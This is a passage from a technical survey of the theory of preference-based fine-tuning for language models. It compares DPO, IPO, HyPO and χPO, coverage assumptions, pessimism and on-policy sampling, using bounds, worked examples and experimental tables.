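Agarwal and colleagues reach a positive result for offline methods such as DPO without assuming all-policy coverage. They require coverage of the optimum only, in a form that depends on the policies under consideration. For each candidate policy, they compare its log-probabilities with the optimum's, after centring both for each prompt. The mean squared difference over the optimum's responses must be at most C times the mean squared difference over the data. Their bound is

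KL(π*_β ‖ π) ≤ √(δ/c) + √(Cδ/c) + (e^R/2) · Cδ/c.

Here δ is the amount by which the policy's expected loss exceeds the minimum, c is the curvature of the loss, and R bounds the difference between the two log-ratios in any pair.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the log-ratios move away from their correct values. If the loss is nearly flat, a policy can have a very small excess loss and still be far from correct, with a mean squared error of order δ/c on the data. On the optimum's responses, that error can be C times larger. The factor e^R comes from the normalizing constant, which sums over all responses, including unlabelled ones.

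The logistic loss in DPO flattens as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, while IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two on TL;DR, a standard data set for summarizing online posts, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Both improved for about 2,000 steps, after which DPO collapsed and IPO stayed near its peak.

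At the end of training, the average gap between the two log-ratios was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The curvature at those points was 0.00066 for DPO and 2 for IPO. If we use the average gaps as estimates of R, e^R is about 6 × 10^31 for DPO and 108 for IPO, so by then the guarantee for DPO is too weak to be useful. Taken literally, the assumption requires an even larger R for both methods, because R must cover every possible text. For texts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, R would have to be at least about 4,300.

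Under DPO the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell steeply, so probability was moving to responses outside the labelled pairs, as in the counterexample. The decline was much milder under IPO, which also uses no fresh samples, so part of DPO's problem in this experiment seems to come from its loss and not from training offline. A better loss still can't make up for missing coverage, because IPO also fails on the three-response example.

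### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues test their explanation with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss and adds the control on drift that DPO lacks. At each step, the trainer computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It then samples new responses from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence from π_ref, and adds a penalty on that divergence with weight λ. HyPO needs no reward model or new labels. In the example above, the leaked response would make up 9.5 per cent of the new samples. Each of these would have a log-ratio of about 25 if the response's base probability were 10^−12, so the penalty would strongly discourage it.

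If the trainer could keep the KL divergence below 2R′/β, this version of DPO would have the same guarantee as reinforcement learning under local coverage. In practice R′ is unknown, so Song and colleagues tune λ.

| Model | Measure | Before preference training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, TL;DR | Win rate | – | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| | KL divergence from π_ref | 0 | 44.9 | 27.1 |
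| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | Win rate | – | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| | KL divergence from π_ref | 0 | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 25.3% | 30.9% | 32.2% |
| | MT-Bench average, out of 10 | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |
| | Average of five academic benchmarks | 65.07 | 65.34 | 65.51 |

The Pythia results average three runs, with GPT-4 judging 600 summaries. The reductions in KL divergence are large compared with the variation between runs. The win-rate gain at 1.4B is less certain, at 4.3 points with a standard deviation between runs of about 2.5 for each method. Song and colleagues also trained the 2.8B model for five passes over the data, and HyPO again drifted less than DPO.

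The Llama result is harder to interpret. Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers. HyPO's penalty on fresh samples also included a term that penalized length, so we can't tell how much of its gain on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, came from controlling the KL divergence. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, HyPO only avoided the drop in score that DPO caused. HyPO was also slower, taking 18 hours for one pass over the data, compared with 3 for DPO.

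*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) likewise finds that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favours solutions with a small KL divergence from the base model. But the comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how reinforcement learning would compare with DPO.

HyPO's win rate on TL;DR is still below PPO's. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory is incomplete, and suggest that a learned reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit reward.

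### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, develop that suggestion. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on the separation theorem. They first prove an equivalence: if the reward models and the policies can represent exactly the same reward functions, and training optimizes both perfectly, the two routes have the same set of solutions, whatever the coverage. (The version with a base policy also assumes that the available policies include the best ones overall.)

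This does not contradict the separation theorem, because the equivalence drops the limit on the reward model that protected reinforcement learning. With a reward model that could score the third response 2.65 above the ordinary one, reinforcement learning would reproduce DPO's leak exactly.

In practice the two routes still give different results. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares them using the DPO loss and the same human labels for both. For the online runs, a reward model trained on those labels ranks 25 sampled responses to each prompt, and the highest and lowest form a new preference pair. On TL;DR with Pythia 1.4B, offline DPO won 49.7 per cent of comparisons with human summaries, and a second pass over the data raised this to 52.2. Online DPO won 56.1 per cent when it started from the original model and 59.3 when it started from the offline DPO model. With Pythia 2.8B, offline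 DPO won 54.9 per cent, and the same two online runs won 60.8 and 59.4 respectively.

Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn to do it from fewer labels. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while DPO searches all policies. In support, they find that a 1.4B reward model picks the best of several summaries from a 6.9B model almost as well as a 6.9B reward model. A separately trained 1.4B reward model also assigns held-out comparisons a likelihood of 0.593, against 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward.

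The difference in likelihood matters for the upper bounds, which multiply a coverage coefficient by √ε. Song and colleagues compare the two methods at the same ε and attribute the gap to coverage. If a separate reward model also has a smaller ε, reinforcement learning could do better even with identical coverage.

Swamy and colleagues accept that weak regularization contributes to DPO's deficit, but doubt that it explains all of it. They point to HyPO's remaining gap and to the good results of SimPO, a related method whose loss doesn't use the base policy. They also note that their own online and offline runs use the same regularizer. I find this last point less convincing than the other two. In the run that starts from the offline DPO model, the new pairs come from that model, so a leaked response can turn up in a pair, get a low score and lose probability.

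They also tested tasks on which judging a response should be no easier than writing one, and the gap between offline and online DPO almost disappeared. On two-word summaries, for example, offline DPO won 21.9 per cent of comparisons and online DPO won 23.2 per cent. But shortening the responses also improves coverage, because there are far fewer two-word texts than full summaries, so both explanations predict this result.

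The other test better separates the judging explanation from the coverage explanation. It scored full-length summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the model can't see. A judge would effectively have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354. The responses were as long as before, so coverage alone doesn't explain why the gap vanished. The result favours the judging explanation, but it doesn't rule out a role for coverage, because reinforcement learning gets little useful signal from a reward model that can't learn the score, however well the data cover the responses.

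## Is it enough for the data to cover the best policy?

Covering the best policy is enough for offline learning if the learner uses pessimism, which means marking down policies for which it has little evidence. Such a learner can match any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover everything else badly. The usual methods lack this guarantee. DPO provably fails in some cases where a good policy is well covered, and Song and colleagues suspect that ordinary reinforcement learning on a learned reward does too.

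### How a well-sampled best response can lose

Suppose a data set contains thousands of comparisons involving the best response to a prompt. It also contains 100 worse responses, each with a reward 1 lower and each compared only three times, always with the best response. A worse response wins a single comparison with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, and at least two out of three with probability 0.18. So about 18 of the 100 will look better than the best response by chance. A learner that estimates each reward separately and maximizes the estimate will choose one of them. Extra labels for the best response don't help, because the errors are in the estimates for the worse responses.

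Pessimism lowers each estimate by an amount that depends on how little evidence supports it. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* analyses a simple version for direct reward scores. With S prompts and A responses per prompt, the learner averages the N scores of each response and subtracts

√(4 · ln(2SA/δ) / N),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For one prompt, 101 responses and δ = 0.05, this takes 3.3 off an average of three scores but only 0.06 off an average of 10,000. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response with three scores has almost no chance of coming out on top.

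To see why this removes the need for all-policy coverage, write J₀(π) for the expected reward of π without any penalty, and Ĵ₀(π) for the same quantity under the lowered estimates. The learner outputs the policy π̂ that maximizes Ĵ₀. Its shortfall against any other policy π is

J₀(π) − J₀(π̂) = [J₀(π) − Ĵ₀(π)] + [Ĵ₀(π) − Ĵ₀(π̂)] + [Ĵ₀(π̂) − J₀(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximizes Ĵ₀. The third is at most zero whenever the lowered estimates are all below the true rewards, which happens with high probability. That leaves only the first bracket, the error on π's own responses, so the data need to cover only π. Without pessimism, the third bracket can be large because the learner picked π̂ for its high estimates.

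### Why a KL penalty is too weak

DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward penalize policies for moving away from π_ref, but Huang and colleagues prove that this KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. If a reward model has mean squared error m on the base policy's responses, its average error on the responses of π can be as large as √(C_avg(π) · m), up to constants. A penalty that offsets this error has to grow with the density ratio, but the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. For a policy that always gives the same response, one with base probability 1/2,000, C_avg is 2,000 and the KL divergence is 7.6.

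Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has one prompt, four responses and n comparisons. The learner is given two candidate reward functions, one of which is correct.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Reward under the wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rare and good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | the rest | 0 | 0 |

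With n = 1,000, the chance that neither rare response appears among the 2,000 sampled responses is 13.5 per cent. When neither appears, the two candidates fit the labels equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. Nobody could expect the learner to find the rare good response from these data. But the safe response makes up half of the samples, and a policy that always gives it has a coverage coefficient of only 2.

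If the learner settles on the wrong candidate, the outcome depends on the penalty. At β = 0.05, solving exactly for the optimum gives the following policies.

| Penalty | Safe response | Rare bad response | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.022 |
| KL plus half the χ² divergence | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.497 |

The KL-regularized policy has also lowered the probability of both responses that appear in the data, as DPO did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

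A larger β makes the KL-regularized policy safer. The safe and the rare bad response are equally likely at β = 1/(2 ln n), about 0.072 here, and the safe one is more likely above that. But a large β also stops the policy from pursuing small rewards that the data support. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, where the safe response is only slightly better than the rest, and show that every β of at least 1/(2 ln n) then leaves a shortfall of at least ln 2/(16 ln n) when the learner is unlucky. Reducing this shortfall below 0.001 would take more than 10^18 comparisons. So for any β, the policy either follows the wrong estimate or learns extremely slowly.

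The unlucky event includes a tie that goes the wrong way, as in the lower bound for online DPO.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A popular remedy for DPO's drift is to add a supervised term, α · β · E[log π(y|x)], averaged over responses from π_ref. Maximizing this term together with the DPO likelihood encourages the policy to keep the base policy's typical responses probable. Several papers from 2024 derived this method from a pessimistic objective and proved single-policy guarantees for it. Their proofs assume the set of candidate reward functions is convex, so the average of any two candidates is also a candidate.

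Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without convexity. In the four-response example, the two candidates are identical except that they swap the rare responses, which have the same base probability. The supervised term therefore has the same value for both resulting policies and can't break the tie.

If the class of reward functions were convex, it would also contain the average of the two candidates, which gives a reward of 1/2 to the safe response and to both rare ones. The combined objective would select this average, because it fits the labels just as well and the policy could gain less by favouring a rare response. The resulting policy gives the safe response 99.8 per cent of the time. A class of neural networks of fixed size is generally not convex, so the earlier proofs don't carry over to language models. The supervised term may still help in practice, but having data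 that cover a good policy well isn't enough to guarantee that it will.

### Changing one function in DPO

Huang and colleagues build the stronger penalty into DPO itself. Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), starts from the objective

J₀(π) − β · [ ½ χ²(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π ‖ π_ref) ],

where χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = C_avg(π) − 1. The penalty thus contains the average coverage coefficient directly. Let z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If we set the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities for each prompt adding up to one, the optimal policy satisfies

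r(x,y) = β(z + log z) + λ(x),

where λ(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. In DPO's version of this formula the bracket contains only log z. As in DPO, the unknown constant cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses, which leaves the loss

−log σ( β φ(z⁺) − β φ(z⁻) ), with φ(z) = z + log z.

χPO also clips the difference inside σ to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max. The logarithm has to stay in φ for a technical reason. With a pure χ² penalty, the optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then breaks down. Any positive weight on the KL term prevents this, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the weight.

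The extra z reduces how far a policy can shift toward responses with high estimated reward. The mixed penalty lowers the cap on the density ratio from exp(R_max/β) to 1 + R_max/β. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap drops from about 22,000 to 11.

This protection also limits improvement when the high estimate is correct. In the earlier two-response example, π*_β raises the probability of the excellent response from 0.0001 to 0.688, while the χPO optimum with the same β raises it only to about 0.0009. To reach 0.688, a trainer would have to lower β below 0.00015, and a penalty that small is safe only with a very large data set.

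### The guarantee, factor by factor

The theorem for χPO concerns n comparisons between pairs of responses drawn from π_ref, with Bradley-Terry labels and rewards between 0 and R_max, where R_max is at least 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, for every policy π at once,

J₀(π) − J₀(π̂) ≤ c · [ V e^(2R_max) √(C_avg(π) · L/n) + β · C_avg(π) + V² e^(4R_max) · L/(βn) ].

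Here c is a constant and L = log(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of policies in Π, the class the learner can choose from. For every policy in Π, V bounds the difference between the implicit rewards of any two responses to the same prompt. Π must also contain the optimum of the mixed objective.

The first term is the error in the estimated reward of π. The second is the cost of penalizing π itself, which grows with β. The third is what remains of the error on the learned policy's own responses, and the proof that it is small is the heart of the argument. Leaving out constants, that error minus the penalty is at most

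√(C_avg(π̂) · m) − β · C_avg(π̂) ≤ m/(4β),

however large C_avg(π̂) is, because the penalty eventually outgrows the square root. With a KL penalty, the subtracted part would be only β times an average logarithm, which may be tiny next to the square root.

If a trainer tunes β for a particular π, the first term dominates, and about C_avg(π) · V² e^(4R_max) · L/ε² comparisons are enough for a shortfall of ε. This tuning requires knowing C_avg(π), and a trainer usually doesn't know it. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n removes that requirement, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with the square of C_avg(π).

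The guarantee for χPO holds for every policy at once, so even if the data cover the best policy badly, χPO still competes with the best of the well-covered policies. π_ref is one of them, with a coverage coefficient of 1, so with enough data the learned policy can't be much worse than the model it started from.

The factor V² e^(4R_max) grows rapidly with the reward range. If every policy comes from a reward model with bounded scores, V is at most 2R_max, so the factor is at most about 220 for R_max = 1 and 49 billion for R_max = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute the exponential to the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier analyses contain it too. Under this model, a labeller prefers the better response 99.3 per cent of the time when the gap in reward is 5 and 99.8 per cent when it is 6, so it takes many labels to tell these gaps apart.

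The assumed bound on V resembles all-policy coverage, because it forces every policy in the class to have a worst-case coefficient of at most about V/β. Huang and colleagues say this limit follows from bounded rewards and the new penalty, whatever the data look like. The limit also doesn't explain the theorem's rate. Putting V/β into an ordinary all-policy bound and choosing the best β would give a shortfall of order n^(−1/3), while the theorem gives n^(−1/2).

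### χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with reference summaries on 512 prompts. The win rates below are percentages averaged over three runs, with standard errors.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
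| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the standard setting, with β = 0.05 and one pass, χPO and DPO perform about equally well. χPO does better with longer training or weaker regularization, where the theory predicts that DPO will rely on bad estimates. At the same β, χPO also stayed much closer to π_ref in KL divergence. Overtraining still hurts χPO, which dropped to 48.0 after four passes.

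Large density ratios made training unstable, so in their experiments Huang and colleagues replaced the function in the theorem with z^α + γ log z, with some clipping, and searched over α and γ. Their settings list exponents of 1.25 and 2.00, which seem to be 1 + α. If so, only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes used z itself, and the others used z^(1/4), which is 10 when z is 10,000. They state that a similar guarantee holds for these weaker penalties, with a slower rate. DPO had no extra parameters to search over, which gave χPO some advantage. I take the results as evidence that a penalty stronger than KL makes offline training more robust, but not as a test of the χ² penalty in particular.

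The single-policy guarantee also holds with noisy labels after a further small change to the loss. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so a single wrong label can dominate the fit, whereas the squared difference never exceeds 1. With this change, the guarantee holds when some labels are corrupted, and when annotators flip their labels at random to protect their privacy. Corruption does more damage after this flipping than before it.

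### Faster rates for the KL-regularized objective

The theorem for χPO is about plain expected reward, for which the number of samples has to grow like 1/ε². If the KL penalty is part of the goal, on the order of 1/ε samples can be enough. This is because the net value J_β is curved around its maximum, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the error squared. At β = 0.1, a reward error of 0.01 lowers J_β by at most about 0.001.

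Earlier analyses reached order 1/ε only with all-policy coverage, or single-policy coverage only with order 1/ε². The first to combine the two were Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. Their algorithm fits a reward function to direct scores, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and puts the result into the exact formula for the regularized optimum. The shortfall in J_β is then at most

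(1/β) · E[(r(x,y) − r̂(x,y))²],

where y comes from the regularized optimum for some reward function between r and the lowered estimate r̂. In general this intermediate policy is unknown, so the earlier proofs had to cover every possibility. Pessimism removes the problem. Since r̂ is never above r, moving from r toward r̂ takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The mean squared error is therefore largest at the starting point, which is π*_β, and covering that one policy is enough.

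Zhao and colleagues measure coverage by D². For each response, they divide the squared disagreement between two candidate reward functions on that response by the pair's mean squared disagreement on the data, and take the largest ratio over all pairs. D² is the average of these maximums over the responses of π*_β. It can be small even if some density ratios are huge, provided responses share features, but it can be far larger than C_max when they share none. If the base policy spreads its probability evenly over A unrelated responses to one prompt, D² is A even when the average is taken over the base policy's own responses.

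The lower bound uses C_max. For any coefficient C between 2 and exp(1/(4β)), there are problems in which every algorithm needs on the order of C · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} samples, times a factor for the complexity of the reward class. Better algorithms therefore can't remove the dependence on coverage. The result applies only to coefficients up to about 12 when β = 0.1, but up to about 270,000 when β = 0.02.

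Zhao and colleagues prove that if the goal itself contains a χ² penalty, order 1/(βε) samples are enough, with no pessimism and no coverage coefficient. Their simulations agree. The stronger penalty limits this result by making the target less ambitious. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the best policy under a pure χ² penalty gives the excellent response only 0.11 per cent of the time.

Two papers from May 2026 fill in more of the picture. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* considers S prompts with A unrelated responses each. Its upper and lower bounds on the number of scores agree up to logarithmic factors, at

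S · A · C_max(π*_β) · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²},

for both strong and weak regularization. The fast rate takes over once the target shortfall ε is below β. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the formula gives about 14 million scores for a shortfall of 0.01, where the slow rate alone would give 140 million.

The factor A is surprising because the corresponding result without regularization doesn't contain it. It appears because a KL-regularized policy spreads its probability over all equally good responses. Suppose the base policy is uniform over 300 responses, of which 100 are equally good and 200 are slightly worse. As β shrinks, π*_β becomes uniform over the good ones, so its coefficient is only 3, but the learner still has to work out which of the 300 responses are the good ones. For full texts, A is extremely large, so bounds of this kind are useful only if the responses share features.

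*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* reverses the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the base policy's responses and mainly penalizes a policy for dropping them. With this penalty, regularization no longer caps the coverage coefficient. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the excellent response about 90 per cent of the time no matter how rare it is under π_ref, so the coefficient grows without limit as that response becomes rarer.

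With pessimism, the required sample size is still of order 1/(βε), but the upper bound contains C_max², and the matching lower bound is proved only for a uniform base policy. The paper therefore establishes how the sample size depends on ε and β under strong regularization, but not how it depends on coverage. Under weak regularization, it proves that the slower 1/ε² rate applies again, but it does not find the exact point where the rate changes when there are more than two responses.

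*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* avoids pessimism by plugging the fitted preferences directly into the KL-regularized objective. The method still needs on the order of 1/ε samples offline. As in the paper's online result, the cap from regularization replaces a coverage assumption, and the bound contains a factor of exp(1/β).

| Result | Feedback | Penalty in the goal | Samples for a shortfall of ε |
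|---|---|---|---|
| χPO, Huang and colleagues | Comparisons | None | C_avg(π) · V² e^(4R_max)/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues | Direct scores | KL | D²/(βε) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Direct scores | χ² | 1/(βε) |
| *On the Optimal Sample Complexity* | Direct scores | KL | S · A · C_max · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} |
| *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits* | Direct scores | Reversed KL | S · A · C_max²/(βε) |
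| *Greedy Sampling* | Comparisons | KL | exp(1/β)/(βε) |

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and factors for the size of the model class. Zhao and colleagues extend their results to comparisons, using a version of D² defined on pairs of responses.

### Covering the pair

A learner can judge a response from its own scores when the data are direct scores, but when the data are comparisons, it also matters what the response was compared with. Suppose a prompt has four responses, A to D, and half of the comparisons are between A and B and the other half between C and D. Each response makes up a quarter of the data, so a policy that always gives A has a coverage coefficient of 4. But adding 0.5 to the rewards of both C and D changes none of the label probabilities, so the learner can't tell from any number of labels whether A is better than C.

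The theorem for χPO avoids this by assuming that both responses in a pair are independent draws from π_ref. A and C are then compared as often as their base probabilities imply. The proof compares each policy with π_ref, so it requires accurate reward differences for pairs with one response from π and the other from π_ref. The second response has the same distribution in the data, so the density ratio for the pair is π/π_ref, and C_avg(π) also measures the coverage of pairs. If a preference data set pairs responses differently, for example by comparing only answers from the same source, a separate check is needed that its pairs connect the responses of interest.

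### Preferences without a reward function

Human preferences can be circular, in which case no reward function can represent them. A common substitute for the best policy is the minimax winner, the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. Its win rate is guaranteed to be at least 50 per cent, counting ties as half a win, because a player could always get 50 per cent by copying the opponent's policy.

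Huang and colleagues prove that covering this policy is not enough. They construct two preference models, each with a minimax winner whose worst-case coefficient is at most 2. Even when the learner knows that one of the two models is correct, any algorithm, given any number of labels, produces a policy that remains a fixed distance from a minimax winner in at least one of the two cases.

This can happen with just three responses, A, B and C. The data contain only A and B, each half the time, and labellers are indifferent between the two.

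| | A against C | B against C | Minimax winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | A wins 75% | C wins 100% | A |
| Second case | C wins 100% | B wins 75% | B |

The winning response has a coefficient of 2 in both cases, but the data look the same. If the learner always gives A, it loses every comparison with C in the second case. If it gives A and B equally often, it loses to C 62.5 per cent of the time in both cases. It does best by giving all three responses equally often, but some opponent still beats it 58.3 per cent of the time.

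A reward function would rule this out. If labellers are indifferent between A and B, the two have equal rewards and must do equally well against C. A learner that has no data on C might miss a better response, but it could still match any policy limited to A and B. In the game, C matters even if the learner never uses it, because an opponent can. Huang and colleagues therefore need a stronger condition for their iterative version of χPO. For every policy, the data must cover some response policy that does nearly as well against it as the best one.

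*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* nevertheless proves a rate of order 1/ε for general preferences. The two results are compatible because its game applies a KL penalty to both players. In the three-response example, an opponent that used C would incur an infinite penalty, since C has base probability zero. If C were merely rare, the penalty would limit how often the opponent could profitably use it, but the number of labels would again grow by a factor of exp(1/β).

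## How much does labelling new samples from the updated model help?

Labelling new samples from the updated model helps most when the base policy covers the regularized optimum poorly and the required accuracy is high. The first batch still comes from the base policy, so it has to be large enough to include some informative comparisons. If training on that batch moves the model toward the optimum, the next batch contains more of the responses that are likely under the optimum.

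Large developers already label new samples from updated models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 had people compare responses from updated models about once a week. Llama 2's developers combined 1.5 million existing comparisons with 1.4 million new ones.

Xiong and colleagues also analyse a version of this procedure. In each round, the learner fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far and computes the regularized optimal policy for that model. It then draws one response from this policy and one from a reference policy. Their bound on the shortfall gets smaller as the combined data, old and new, better cover the difference in features between the true optimum and the reference policy. They expect new data to help because the updated policies come closer to the optimum, but they argue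 this only qualitatively, and the rate they prove ignores any coverage from the new data. Kim and colleagues later turned the idea into a theorem, which they call the coverage improvement principle.

### How coverage depends on distance from the optimum

Kim and colleagues study linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ · φ(x,y)).

The feature vector φ(x,y) has length at most 1, and the weight vector θ has length at most R. Setting θ to zero gives the base policy. If the reward is linear in the features, the regularized optimum has the same form with some weights θ*, and the true reward is βθ* · φ(x,y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Learning the optimum then means finding θ*.

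If the weights of two policies are a distance r apart, the score θ · φ of any response differs by at most r between them, and so does the logarithm of the normalizing constant. The ratio of their probabilities for any response is therefore at most e^(2r).

Let C(r) be the largest feature coverage coefficient that π*_β can have when the data come from a policy whose weights lie within r of θ*. C(r) is 1 at r = 0 and at most e^(2r), though it can be much smaller.

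In the two-response example with β = 0.1, θ is a single number and θ* is 10. The base policy, at θ = 0, has a coverage coefficient of about 2,150. The coefficient drops to 15 at θ = 5 and to 1.2 at θ = 8. Overshooting θ* raises it again, to 3.9 at θ = 12, because the ordinary response becomes rare.

### What one round does

At the start of a round, the current policy's weights are within r_k of θ*. The learner draws n pairs of responses from this policy, has them labelled, and minimizes the DPO loss on this batch alone. The penalty is still measured relative to π_ref. The proof bounds the distance from the new weights to θ* in four steps.

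1. The fitted policy predicts preferences accurately on pairs like those in the batch. The mean squared error of its predicted probabilities is of order d/n, up to logarithms, where d is the number of features.
2. A small error in a predicted probability implies a small error in the reward difference, because the rewards are bounded and the sigmoid function σ has a positive slope everywhere. This step costs a factor of e^(4βR).
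3. Over pairs from the current policy, the mean squared error in the reward difference equals 2β² · (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ V(π_k) (θ̂ − θ*), where V(π_k) is the covariance matrix of the sampled features. The batch therefore determines θ* only along directions in which the sampled responses vary.
4. By the definition of the coverage coefficient, V(π_k) is at least V(π*_β)/C(r_k). If the optimum's own responses have variance at least λ along every direction, this gives a bound on the distance from θ̂ to θ*.

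Put together, these steps give the recursion

r_{k+1}² = A · C(r_k)/n, with A = 52 · d · e^(4βR) · ln(9βRn/δ)/(λβ²),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. If n is large enough, the new distance is smaller than the old one. Policies within the smaller distance cover the optimum better, so the next batch of the same size leaves a smaller error. This continues until C is close to 1, after which the error stays near √(A/n), and only a larger batch can reduce it.

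If n is too small, the bound doesn't guarantee any progress, and an update may even move the policy away from θ*. This happened in the earlier example, where a single wrong label made the better response practically impossible to sample. Large batches make such a move unlikely.

### Three rounds in the two-response example

The table below covers three rounds of 500,000 labelled pairs each. It replaces the theorem's constants with the usual large-sample formula for the standard error of a logistic fit. For the second and third rounds, it uses the worst coefficient within one standard error of θ*.

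| Round | Feature coverage coefficient | Error in the estimated reward gap afterwards | Labelled pairs so far | Pairs needed offline for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,150 | 0.226 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.011 | 1 million | 217 million |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.005 | 1.5 million | 1.03 billion |

In the first round, only about 100 of the 500,000 pairs contain both responses. These 100 comparisons give a crude estimate of the reward gap, whose true value is 1, but it is good enough to produce a policy that gives both responses fairly often, so tens of thousands of pairs in the second batch are informative. A fourth round would reduce the error only from 0.0050 to 0.0049, because coverage is already almost perfect.

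New labels help more when the answer has to be more accurate. After one round they give no advantage, because the first batch is offline data. After two rounds, the shortfall in net value J_β is roughly 0.0001, and offline learning would need about 217 million pairs to match that. For a shortfall of 0.01, new labels reduce the number of pairs needed by much less, because offline learning needs only the three million or so pairs estimated earlier and on-policy learning would need at most a million.

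### The lower bound for offline learning

The lower bound of Xie and colleagues concerns only how long it can take to sample a better response for the first time. Kim and colleagues prove a second lower bound, which describes how quickly the error shrinks once the data contain informative pairs. It applies to every method that learns from pairs sampled from π_ref.

They consider one prompt with d unrelated responses. The optimum is close to uniform, but the base policy makes at least one response as rare as the limit R permits. A pair from the base policy is then much less informative about that response than a pair from the optimum. Leaving out factors of d, any estimator has a worst-case expected error of at least order

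√(C(R)/n).

Offline learning therefore needs about C(R)/ε² labelled pairs to reach a parameter error of ε. If another model wrote the responses, that model's coefficient applies instead.

The distance measure changes how the lower bound depends on the dimension d. If distance is the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, the base policy can make nearly all the responses rare, and the learner has to resolve each of them. With Euclidean distance, the worst base policy makes only one response extremely rare, and the lower bound loses its usual dependence on d.

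### The guarantee for on-policy DPO

The convergence theorem applies the recursion repeatedly. Suppose β is of order 1/R and each batch has at least about C(R) pairs, up to factors of d, λ and logarithms. After K rounds, with high probability,

‖θ̂_K − θ*‖² ≤ max{ c · R²/n, R² · q^(2K) }.

Here c contains the omitted factors, and q, which is between 0 and 1, determines how much the distance shrinks per round. The trainer can aim for a smaller q by using larger batches. The first term is the error that remains when coverage is good, and the second falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

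About ln(R/ε) rounds are enough to bring the second term down to ε², which gives the following comparison.

| Method | Labelled pairs for a parameter error of ε |
|---|---|
| Offline learning | at least about C(R)/ε² |
| On-policy DPO | at most about the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · ln(R/ε) |

Neither method is guaranteed to learn anything until it has about C(R) pairs. On-policy sampling doesn't reduce this initial number, but it changes how many more pairs are needed afterwards, because C(R) is multiplied by 1/ε² only for the offline learner.

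Kim and colleagues call the difference an exponential separation in overhead. Only the factor that multiplies coverage improves exponentially, falling from 1/ε² to a logarithm. The on-policy total still grows like 1/ε² when ε is very small, but that term is multiplied by R² instead of C(R).

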